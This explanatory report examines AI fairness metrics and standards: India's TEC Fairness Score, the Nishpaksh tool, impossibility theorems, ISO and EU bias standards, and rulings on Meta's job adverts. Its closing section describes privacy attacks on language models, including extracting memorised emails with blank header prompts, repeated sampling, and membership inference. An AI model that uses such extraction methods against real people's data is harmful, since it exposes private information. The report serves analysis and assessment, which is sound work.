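Each metric can mislead. Statistical parity difference ignores qualifications, so in this example even a perfect tool, which would invite 50 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women, would show a gap of 0.05. Equal opportunity difference avoids this problem but requires knowing who was qualified, and past hiring decisions are a poor guide to that if they were biased.

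Average odds difference can be close to zero when the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate have opposite signs. In a test in Agarwal and colleagues' 2022 paper, a model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. After the researchers balanced the data by gender, the true positive rate was about 0.08 higher for women and the false positive rate about 0.06 higher for men, but the average odds difference was only 0.006.

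The assessor must also decide how large a gap to tolerate. The 2022 paper used a band of 0.10 on either side of the ideal value and suggested a narrower band for cases where bias would do more damage. For comparison, it cited the US "four-fifths rule" for hiring, under which a group suffers an adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's. The operator's tool passes that rule, since 48 is about 83 percent of 58, but its statistical parity difference is exactly at the edge of the band. The choice of metrics matters all the more because a system often cannot satisfy all of them at once.

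### The Bias Index and the Fairness Score

In the third step, the assessor runs the system on test data and calculates the chosen metrics for each protected attribute. The assessor then uses the results to calculate two composite numbers.

The Bias Index summarises the gaps for one attribute. The assessor subtracts a reference value R from each metric M, squares the results, averages them and takes the square root:

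BI = √[((M₁ − R₁)² + (M₂ − R₂)² + … + (Mₙ − Rₙ)²) / n]

The reference is the ideal value, which is 0 for a difference between groups and 1 for a ratio. The Fairness Score combines the indices of all m attributes in the same way and subtracts the result from 1:

FS = 1 − √[(BI₁² + BI₂² + … + BIₘ²) / m]

The operator's gender gaps were 0.10, 0.06 and 0.08. Suppose it also compares applicants from two regions and finds gaps of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.26 on the same metrics. All the reference values are 0, so the calculation is:

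- Gender: √[(0.10² + 0.06² + 0.08²) / 3] ≈ 0.08
- Region: √[(0.30² + 0.24² + 0.26²) / 3] ≈ 0.27
- Fairness Score: 1 − √[(0.08² + 0.27²) / 2] ≈ 0.80

Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so a small gender gap can't completely offset a large regional one. It also removes each gap's sign, so the index would be the same if the tool favoured women by the same amounts.

If the operator adds two attributes, such as religion and marital status, and finds no gaps on either, the score rises to 1 − √[(0.08² + 0.27² + 0 + 0) / 4], or about 0.86, even though applicants from the disadvantaged region are no better off. Adding six such attributes instead of two would raise the score to 0.90, the 2022 paper's threshold for a fair system.

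This can happen without dishonesty. An operator that tests eight attributes is more thorough than one that tests two, and it gets a higher score for the same regional gap. The remedy is to read the Bias Indices alongside the score. The 2022 procedure has the assessor calculate both and check each metric against its tolerance band, but it does not specify what to do when the score passes and one attribute fails.

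The result also depends on how the operator groups people, because each metric compares two groups and India has many regions, languages and castes. If the tool invites 60 percent of applicants from one region and 20 percent from another, and the operator combines equal numbers from both into one group, that group's rate is 40 percent, which may be no different from everyone else's. The method in the 2022 paper also tests each attribute separately, because combinations are hard to test, so the tool could treat the sexes and the regions evenly overall while rejecting most women from one region.

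### How the score behaved in its first tests

The 2022 paper tried the method on seven versions of three public datasets. For each version, the researchers trained a model on 85 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. They applied two metrics to the training data. Statistical parity difference is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes, and disparate impact is the ratio of those rates. They applied three other metrics, including equal opportunity difference and average odds difference, to the trained model's decisions.

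The results for the income data, which come from the 1994 US census, support the method because the Bias Index pointed to the attribute where a correction would help most. The index was 0.19 for race, 0.31 for gender and 0.49 for marital status, and the Fairness Score was 0.65. Balancing the training data by marital status lowered the index for that attribute to 0.06. It also lowered the gender index to 0.07, probably because the two attributes overlap in the data. The Fairness Score rose to 0.89.

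The results for an insurer's customer data are harder to defend. The favourable outcome was interest in buying vehicle insurance, and the printed metrics imply rates of about 14 percent for men and 10 percent for women. The difference between the rates is only 0.03, but their ratio is 0.75, which is 0.25 short of its ideal value of 1. The ratio accounts for about 98 percent of the squared distance in the index. It lowered the score to 0.888, just below the 0.9 line, even though the paper concluded that the data showed no significant gender bias. Without the ratio, the score would be 0.98, so the choice of metrics can decide whether a system passes.

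The model used the German Credit dataset to predict who was a good credit risk. Balancing the training data by sex raised the Fairness Score from 0.896 to 0.914, which put the system above the threshold. But the gaps between men and women grew, from 0.07 to 0.09 in the true positive rate and from 0.13 to 0.17 in the false positive rate. The score improved partly because balancing gave both training-data metrics their ideal values. If the index used only the three metrics that describe the model's decisions, it would have risen from 0.104 to 0.112, meaning more bias. The original dataset has only 1,000 records, so chance may explain some of the change. Still, a score that mixes the two kinds of metric can improve because the data is cleaner, even if the lending decisions that matter to borrowers are no fairer.

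Mixing them also makes scores hard to compare. If a developer refuses to share its training data, the 2022 procedure lets the certifier skip the metrics that require that data and note this on the certificate. Two systems could then both score 0.91 based on different sets of metrics.

### The Nishpaksh test

Nishpaksh, whose name is Hindi for "impartial", is a web-based program meant to make the standard practical. It combines the questionnaire, the metrics and the final report. Prakash and colleagues tested it on the COMPAS data, records about US criminal defendants that researchers often use to study bias. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

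The researchers trained three models to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For the baseline model, which they called fair, they used a constraint meant to equalise the rate of positive predictions between groups. They trained the race model with race-sensitive data and the gender model with gender-related data, both without a constraint. They then measured all three on data that the models had not seen before:

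| Metric | Baseline model | Race model | Gender model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Normalised disparate impact (the ratio minus 1) | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalised odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

Zero means parity on all five metrics. The baseline's printed figures are further from zero than the race model's on every metric, although the paper describes the baseline as the closest to parity. The first two metrics imply that the baseline made a positive prediction for about 44 percent of one group and 25 percent of the other, compared with about 39 and 29 percent for the race model.

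One possible explanation is that the baseline column compares men with women while the race column compares racial groups. The paper does not say which attribute the baseline figures refer to. The constraint might also have worked on the training data but failed on new data, or somebody might have swapped two columns. The printed results do not show which of these happened.

The paper's description of the data uses 1 for a defendant who reoffended, but its formulas treat 1 as the favourable outcome. If the researchers did not reverse the coding, the positive figures in the race column mean that the model predicted reoffending more often for white defendants. The equalised odds figures are half what they should be, because they average the gaps in the true and false positive rates, while the paper's formula adds them.

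#### A different reference point

The formula for the Bias Index in the Nishpaksh paper measures each model's distance from the baseline model. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene describe the standard as comparing a system with ideal values, as the 2022 paper did. The text on Nishpaksh reports no Bias Index or Fairness Score for any of the models, but the printed metrics are enough to calculate the index both ways:

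| Model | Bias Index measured from ideal values | Bias Index measured from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.38 | 0 |
| Race model | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Gender model | 0.41 | 0.76 |

The baseline is about twice as biased as the race model when both are measured against ideal values. It still gets a perfect result when measured against itself, as any model would. A company allowed to choose its own baseline could therefore pick a biased one and earn a good score by building a system that resembled it.

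This may be a mistake in the paper and not in the software. Intellicom Lab, the Indian research group behind Nishpaksh, has published the code, so an outside assessor can check which reference it uses. Anyone who relies on a Nishpaksh report should check this first.

The test would provide little evidence of how the tool performs in India, even with clean figures. It used American court records and compared people by sex and by whether they were white, so it did not cover caste, region or any telecom service. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene themselves warn that a label such as "non-white" can hide differences within a group. Nishpaksh can calculate 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how much a gap might vary by chance, but the printed table has none.

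### What industry asked TEC to change

Two industry groups commented on the draft in early 2023. BSA represents software companies such as Microsoft, IBM and SAP, and nasscom represents India's technology industry.

BSA (2023) supported the aim of the standard but objected to much of the method. It wanted TEC to cover only high-risk systems. TEC partly met this request, since the questionnaire adjusts the assessment to the level of risk, but low-risk systems can still be assessed. BSA also complained that the draft mentioned the AI life cycle without explaining it. The final standard mostly addresses this complaint by including checks at data collection, training, validation and deployment.

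BSA considered it inconsistent to admit that the right metric depends on context and then prescribe how to score bias, so it asked TEC to instead list the factors an assessor should consider. The final standard lets assessors choose metrics and thresholds for each use but keeps both composite numbers.

BSA objected most strongly to audits by outside firms. It argued that auditors had no agreed criteria and no professional body, that the quality of an audit would depend on its price, and that auditors might misuse the personal data they received. It also worried that regulators in some sectors would require certificates, making the voluntary standard compulsory in those sectors. TEC did not rule out outside audits. Prakash and colleagues designed Nishpaksh's reports around TEC's certification template, for both self-assessment and independent audits.

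The test results partly support both sides. A company that assesses itself can choose the attributes, groups, metrics and thresholds, and any of these choices can turn a failing score into a passing one, which is a good reason to involve an outsider. But BSA was right that an outsider needs fixed criteria, because one honest auditor could have given the insurance data a score of 0.89 and another 0.98.

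BSA also asked TEC to divide the duties between developers and deployers. In the hiring example, the software company knows the training data, but only the operator knows whom it interviews. In listing the elements of the final standard, Agarwal, Kumar and Nene mention neither this division nor alignment with international standards, which BSA had also requested.

nasscom (2023) was more favourable and called standardisation necessary. Its main concern was that fairness differs between sectors, so it recommended worked examples for several of them and trials with the telecom and financial regulators. The final standard answers this only in general terms, by having the assessor choose metrics for the use at hand and test the system in different scenarios. nasscom also wanted TEC to remove notes from the questionnaire that could prejudice an auditor.

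Nasscom also proposed obscuring personal data during testing. This would protect the people in the test data, although the assessor would still need each person's sex or region to calculate the gaps. The Fairness Score would still not measure privacy.

nasscom further suggested that products might carry a label based on their Fairness Score. This would help buyers who cannot test a system themselves, but a label with only the total would hide the regional gap in the hiring example. A label would have to show at least the worst Bias Index as well.

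### Systems that do not fit in a table

The standard focuses on tabular data and supervised learning. Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, for example with one row per applicant and columns for age, region and qualifications. In supervised learning, a developer trains a model on examples with known answers, such as past applicants whom recruiters marked as suitable or unsuitable. Nishpaksh has the same limits for now, according to Intellicom Lab.

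This rules out a lot of current AI. nasscom had suggested trying the draft on Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition to check passengers at Indian airports, but Digi Yatra works on images. An operator's customer service chatbot is also a poor fit because it gives long answers instead of a yes or a no. Its answers might be correct for everyone but have a more patient tone for customers who write in English than for those who write in Hindi.

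Agarwal, Kumar and Nene therefore propose extending the standard. For images, an assessor could record visible attributes such as apparent age and sex in a table and check whether any groups are missing. Another method highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a model's decision, which can show whether the model relies on the background instead of the person.

For text, the standard suggests measuring whether a model associates certain jobs with men or women. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and words with related meanings usually have similar lists. If the list for "engineer" is more similar to the list for "he" than to the list for "she", the model has probably picked up a stereotype. An assessor can also swap "he" and "she" throughout a test and check whether the model does equally well on both versions.

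The proposals for large language models, which generate text, build on these methods. The assessor can compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, or have the model write many texts about different groups and use a second model to rate them for hostility. The second model may be biased too, so a person would need to check a sample of its ratings.

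Adding these results to the Bias Index would be difficult. The index treats a distance of 0.1 as equally serious on every metric. The insurance data showed that this is doubtful even for a difference and a ratio. It makes less sense still for a measure of word associations, because nobody knows how much a given distance affects a customer. Reporting the results separately would be more informative until researchers can link these measures to actual harm.

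### TEC's standards on robustness and incidents

TEC covers other AI failures in separate documents. In late 2024, it consulted on a voluntary standard for rating the robustness of AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure. Robustness means that a system keeps working properly despite faults, unusual inputs or attacks. For example, a model that manages network traffic could treat every region equally and still fail during a storm.

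Another TEC standard, TEC 57090:2025, sets out what a database of AI incidents should contain. Bansal (2025), in *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents*, reported its release in December 2025. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), an earlier proposal that Agarwal co-wrote, sorts incidents by type, affected system, severity, cause and harm. According to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*, the government's draft also called for recording the location and sector.

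The Gazette of India (2026) published a notice on 24 April that lists the incident standard as a standard for telecommunication equipment under the Telecommunications Act 2023. The notice itself does not order anyone to report an incident.

*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) found that existing AI incident databases miss many incidents in critical infrastructure because participation is voluntary and companies have little incentive to report. India has no general AI law that could require reporting, so the paper recommended adding a reporting requirement to telecom rules.

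India is also promoting the idea abroad through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecom standards. In June 2026, India submitted the Department of Telecommunications' *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC* (2026), a revised draft on AI incident databases for cable networks, for an ITU meeting in July.

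## Why fairness measures conflict and who chooses between them

A hiring tool can pass one fairness metric and fail another on the same applicants. This happens when the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, and better data or a better model won't prevent it unless the tool makes almost no mistakes. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most for a given use, and current standards mostly leave that decision to the company that builds the system.

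### One tool and three kinds of equality

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs as mechanics. Fewer women have had the training, so 50 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring tool selects 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones in both groups. The figures follow an example in Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (2026).

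| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants the tool selects | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants the tool selects | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All applicants the tool selects | 45 | 24 |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool's error rates are the same for women and men, so the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference are both zero. A qualified woman has the same chance of being selected as a qualified man. But the tool selects women at only 53 percent of the rate for men, far below the 80 percent threshold in the US four-fifths rule. Its recommendations are also less reliable for women. One in three of the women it recommends is unqualified, compared with one in nine of the men, and a recruiter who notices this has a reason to distrust its recommendations of women.

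The employer could try to fix either problem by giving women a different cut-off score. Here is what might happen if the cut-off for men stayed the same:

| Cut-off for women | Women selected | Qualified women selected | Unqualified women selected | Share of selected women who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 67% |
| Stricter | 9 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1 of 80 (1%) | 89% |
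| Looser | 45 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 26 of 80 (33%) | 42% |

With the stricter cut-off, a recommendation is as reliable for women as for men, but a qualified woman is half as likely to be recommended as a qualified man. With the looser cut-off, the tool recommends as many women as men, but most of the women it recommends are unqualified. Each cut-off meets one of the three fairness measures and fails the other two.

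### The formula behind the conflict

The share of selected people who are qualified is the tool's precision. It depends on the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the base rate p, which is the share of the group that is qualified:

Precision = (p × TPR) / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

The top line counts the qualified people whom the tool selects, and the bottom line counts everyone it selects. For the mechanics, this gives:

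- Men: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89
- Women: (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

The TPR and FPR are the same in both lines, so the difference comes entirely from the base rate. The bottom line is also the selection rate, so the selection rate differs too. When error rates are equal and base rates are not, the selection rates match only if the TPR equals the FPR, which would make the tool no better than random selection.

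Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the same relationship with the false positive rate on the left:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

Suppose the tool still found 80 percent of the qualified women but had to match its precision for men, 89 percent. Its false positive rate for women would have to be 2.5 percent (0.25 × 0.125 × 0.8), so an unqualified man would be four times as likely to get through as an unqualified woman.

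The conflict shrinks as the base rates get closer. If 45 of the women were qualified instead of 20, precision for women would be 87 percent at the original error rates, two points below the figure for men.

### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova derived her result to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

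Both were right. Chouldechova proved that if base rates differ and a tool has the same precision for both groups, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. In the records she examined, of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. The gap in error rates remained large even at the higher threshold for "high risk" preferred by some critics, who had said ProPublica's was too low.

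Her formula allows an exception. A tool that selected 40 qualified men, 16 qualified women and nobody else would have 100 percent precision and equal error rates in both groups, even though it missed some qualified people.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or a no. They considered three conditions, which for the hiring tool would be:

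- **Calibration within groups:** of the men who get a score of 0.7, 70 percent are qualified, and the same is true of the women and of every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** qualified men and qualified women get the same average score.
- **Balance for the negative class:** unqualified men and unqualified women get the same average score.

A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Call the average score of qualified people y and that of unqualified people x, and assume that both are the same for men and women, as the balance conditions require. Then:

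- Men: 0.5 = 0.5y + 0.5x, so x = 1 − y
- Women: 0.2 = 0.2y + 0.8x, so x = 0.25 × (1 − y)

Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means every qualified person gets the top score and everyone else gets zero.

This rules out the exception in Chouldechova's formula. The tool that selected only qualified people would reject 60 men, 10 of them qualified (17 percent), and 84 women, 4 of them qualified (5 percent). Rejected men would be more likely to be qualified than rejected women, so the tool would fail calibration.

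Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the tool with human recruiters would not avoid the problem. The theorem also limits composite scores such as TEC's Fairness Score, which cannot reach 1 if the assessor includes metrics that conflict.

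### How international standards handle the choice

ISO and IEC have published a list of fairness metrics but have not chosen one. Their technical report TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), covers demographic parity (also called statistical parity), equality of opportunity, equalised odds and predictive equality (equal false positive rates). It also traces bias to human thinking, data and engineering decisions. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counted 23 types of bias in the report. A technical report contains no requirements, so a company can use whichever metric it likes.

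ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), contains requirements, although following it is voluntary. It covers systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number, and sets out treatments such as adjusting the training data or changing how the model learns from them. Organisations that follow it must also look for groups that the data do not label, because a model can use a substitute for the label, such as the name of a women's college.

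Under TS 12791, an organisation sets its tolerances for errors, such as a maximum false positive rate, before it evaluates the system, and justifies them in writing. If the system is more accurate for one group than another, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. It must also declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and they must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system works.

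The organisation still has to decide what counts as accurate. In the mechanics example, the tool makes the right decision about 85 of the 100 men (40 selected and 45 rejected) and 88 of the 100 women (16 and 72). It therefore works slightly better for women when judged by the share of right decisions, much worse for them when judged by precision, and equally well for both groups when judged by the two error rates.

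IEEE 7003-2024 focuses on process, requiring developers to document how they looked for harmful bias and what they did about it. According to the scope statement in AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, an entry in a British catalogue of standards, harmful bias can affect groups that no law explicitly protects. These groups might include applicants whom the hiring tool marks down for living far from the workplace. But this record does not determine which metric an employer should use.

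India may soon have these catalogues alongside TEC's scoring method. In September 2025 the Bureau of Indian Standards, the national standards body, proposed adopting both ISO/IEC documents unchanged, in the drafts *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025) and *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2025).

### What the European draft requires

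The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, went out for public comment in October 2026. It matters more than the ISO/IEC documents because it is meant to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Napolitano reports that the draft acknowledges the conflict between fairness metrics and gives providers a procedure for handling it.

The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, race, religion, disability and age. For each risk, it chooses a metric and justifies the choice. It must also set its error tolerances before testing. All of this goes into a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

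The provider also has to show that the system is acceptable. This is stricter than assuming the system is fair until a test proves otherwise, especially when the test includes few people. In the mechanics example, the measured gap in true positive rates is zero, but with only 50 qualified men and 20 qualified women, the 95 percent margin of error is about 21 points in either direction. A provider with a tolerance of 10 points could not rule out a larger gap. It would need about 120 qualified people from each group, which at the women's base rate means testing the tool on about 600 women.

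Testing is compulsory for the data and for the system's output, but only recommended for real-world outcomes. The maker of the hiring tool would have to check which applicants the tool recommends, but not which of them the employer hires. If recruiters ignored most of the women on the list, the compulsory tests would not reveal it.

### The objections to letting providers choose

DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) includes in its scope bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". That phrase omits applicants, although they are the people who lose the interviews. The reference to the Charter limits how far a provider can narrow the list of groups, but the provider still chooses the metric and the tolerance, much as it sets its own acceptance criteria under prEN 18228.

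This lets a company pick a flattering metric. The maker of the hiring tool could choose equal error rates, write a reasonable justification and report no gap, without having to mention that its tool selects about half as many women as men. Fixing the tolerances in advance helps only partly, since a company can run informal trials before the official test.

Napolitano's main objection is that outsiders would not notice. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, and applicants have no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose, which biases it found or how large a gap it considered acceptable. Most high-risk systems under the AI Act, including hiring tools, also do not need an outside audit before they go on the market.

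Outsiders have also had trouble finding out who writes the standards. In July 2025 somebody complained to the European Ombudsman that JTC 21's members and meeting minutes were not public, and that big technology companies dominated the work. The Ombudswoman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's 2026 reply, but she asked the Commission for more transparency.

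European law does not settle the choice of metric either. Davis and Schwemer studied the word "fairness" in four EU laws, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, and consider its legal meaning unclear, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026). Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law, lists ambiguous thresholds and the poor fit between fairness measures and the law among the open challenges.

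### How outsiders found discrimination in Facebook's job adverts

Facebook's job adverts show that outsiders can uncover discrimination a company does not report. In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness placed real job adverts on Facebook in several countries, including France and the Netherlands, without targeting either sex. Facebook's algorithm decided who saw them. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across those countries, men made up 90.9 percent of the audience for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6 percent of the audience for stereotypically female jobs such as preschool teacher. In France, according to Napolitano, women made up only 6 percent of the people who saw the mechanic adverts.

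On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by sex. Indirect discrimination means that a rule or practice looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, describes the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute held that the research was enough to presume discrimination, that Meta had failed to rebut the presumption, and that it had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it.

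France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, also found indirect sex discrimination in a ruling dated 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures, according to NDTV's fuller version of the article. Meta said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its options.

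Meta argued that its algorithm directs adverts to the people most interested in them, just as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. This defence amounts to choosing a fairness metric. Suppose 8 percent of men and 1 percent of women click on job adverts for mechanics, and the algorithm has no other information about them. It gives every man a score of 0.08 and every woman a score of 0.01. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but a woman looking for a job as a mechanic gets the same low score as every other woman and may never see the advert. Kleinberg and colleagues had used online advertising as an example of this conflict nine years earlier.

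The rulings also show how discrimination law can work without a fixed numerical limit. In the Dutch case, a large gap did not prove discrimination by itself, but Meta had to justify it. A company that documents its metric under prEN 18283 could still have to justify a similar gap, because following a standard for the AI Act does not exempt it from discrimination law.

Global Witness could run its test because anyone can buy a Facebook advert and see what kind of audience it reached. But a rejected job applicant sees only her own rejection. To find a pattern in the hiring tool's decisions, an outsider would have to collect results from many applicants or send in matched fake applications, which few people have the time or money to do.

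### The case for leaving the choice to context

Despite these objections, there are good reasons not to write one metric into law. If the tool only decides whom to interview, the looser cut-off for women may be reasonable, since it finds 19 of the 20 qualified women and requires only some extra interviews. The same cut-off would be a bad rule for licensing airline pilots, where selecting 26 unqualified people could lead to deaths. Chouldechova likewise considers statistical parity well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

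The same gap in false positive rates can harm a group in one setting and help it in another. Suppose a high-risk label adds two years to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for one group. Members of that group who would not have reoffended then serve an average of 0.4 years (2 × 0.20) longer than their counterparts in the other group. But some programs use the label to decide who gets extra support after release, and there the group with the higher false positive rate gets more help.

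The right metric also depends on how far the assessor can trust the records of who was qualified. If past managers wrongly marked capable women as unsuitable, a tool could reproduce their judgement with equal error rates for men and women and still be unfair. Comparing selection rates would reveal the gap, but not whether it came from biased records or a real difference in training.

These arguments support using different metrics for different purposes, but not leaving the choice to the provider alone. A regulator could set defaults for hiring, lending and medical care and let companies depart from them with good reason. Providers could also publish the metric, the tolerance and the results for each group without revealing their code. Applicants and campaign groups could then challenge the choice without first having to find out what it was.

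The employer would also need to publish results, because it can change them without changing the model. Suppose it wanted a shorter list of mechanics and raised the cut-off for everyone, so that the tool selected 40 percent of the qualified applicants and 1.25 percent of the unqualified ones. The error rates would still be equal for men and women, but the tool would select about 21 men and 9 women. The selection rate for women would fall from 53 to about 44 percent of the rate for men, and a bias profile based on the original cut-off would not show the change.

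## What a fairness assessment misses on privacy and data quality

A hiring tool can earn a perfect Fairness Score and still be wrong about two in every five applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified. The tool's decisions look like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants the tool selects | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
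| Unqualified applicants the tool selects | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| All applicants the tool selects | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong decisions | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

Every gap between the groups is zero, so the score under India's telecom standard is 1. Tossing a coin for each applicant would also score 1, apart from chance differences.

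The Indian telecom operator's tool, described earlier, had gender gaps of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.08, which would give it a score of 0.92 if gender were the only attribute. But it selected 76 percent of the qualified men and 70 percent of the qualified women, and it was wrong about only 32 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. It worked better for both sexes than the tool with the perfect score, so an operator that bought by score alone would choose the worse tool.

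Nishpaksh, the program for carrying out the Indian standard, reports accuracy and precision alongside the fairness metrics, but Prakash and colleagues leave them out of the Fairness Score. Keeping them separate makes sense, because in a combined score high accuracy could make up for unequal treatment. But a buyer or regulator who sees only the Fairness Score can't tell how accurate the system is.

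Privacy is harder to assess from the same results. Group fairness metrics use three facts about each applicant: the tool's decision, the applicant's group and, for some metrics, whether the applicant was qualified. Two tools that make identical decisions get identical scores, even if one of them can be made to print other applicants' files. An assessor has to try to extract personal data from the tool to find such a leak.

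### How a model can leak personal data

Developers train a language model by having it predict missing or upcoming words in huge amounts of text. The model can learn to reproduce some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation. If the software company trained its hiring tool on old applications, a recruiter might get the tool to reveal a stranger's phone number.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers attacked GPT-J-6B, a language model whose training data included emails from the US energy company Enron. The attack required no special knowledge or access. They sent the model 5,000 prompts that each contained only a blank email header. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails.

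Such counts can easily be too high, because a model prompted to finish a sentence about whom to email will nearly always produce a plausible address, which may be invented. The researchers therefore counted only addresses they could find in the training data.

Even a real address might be a lucky guess, since many companies build addresses from employees' names. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) checked for this by comparing Enron emails that a model had trained on with others it had never seen. The share of details the model recovered depended on which part of the surrounding text the researchers supplied:

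| | Emails the model had trained on | Emails it had never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses recovered | 1.95% to 6.33% | 0% to 0.12% |
| Phone numbers recovered | 1.43% to 4.56% | 0.05% to 0.16% |

Guesswork therefore explains only a small part of the leak. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows why researchers need this kind of comparison. ChatGPT can repeat a Star Trek quotation word for word on request, but it can also repeat prose it has never seen, so an exact copy does not prove memorisation.

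Models memorise some texts much more readily than others. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of the sequences in their training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises research indicating that memorisation increases with model size and with repetition in the data. A person who sent the same CV to 20 employers could therefore be more exposed than someone who applied once.

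A quick test can miss much of this. Many studies recorded only the text a model produces when it always picks the most likely next word, so they missed passages it produces only occasionally. If a tool has a 1 percent chance of printing an applicant's file on each attempt, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95 percent chance of getting it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Learning this can be harmful in itself. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that someone was in the data reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. In the strongest versions, the attacker also trains reference models, some with the record and some without it, to see how much difference the record makes.

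Researchers often measure the success of a membership inference attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

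The risk can be greater when a company fine-tunes a model, training it further on a smaller dataset of its own. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), an attack on Llama 3.1 70B using clinical notes reached 0.774.

An AUC does not show how sure an attacker can be that a particular person was in the training data. In the same test, a rival attack identified 12.2 percent of the training records while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. If 500 of 1,000 people were in the training data, it would flag 61 of them and 5 outsiders, so 92 percent of its flags would be right. If only 100 of 10,000 people were in the data, it would flag about 12 of them and 99 outsiders, so most of its flags would be wrong.

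*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reviews studies which found that members of under-represented groups are often easier to detect through membership inference. A hiring tool trained on data with few women could therefore invite men and women at equal rates and still leak more about the women. None of the metrics in the Fairness Score would detect this inequality.

### SyRI and privacy harm without a leak

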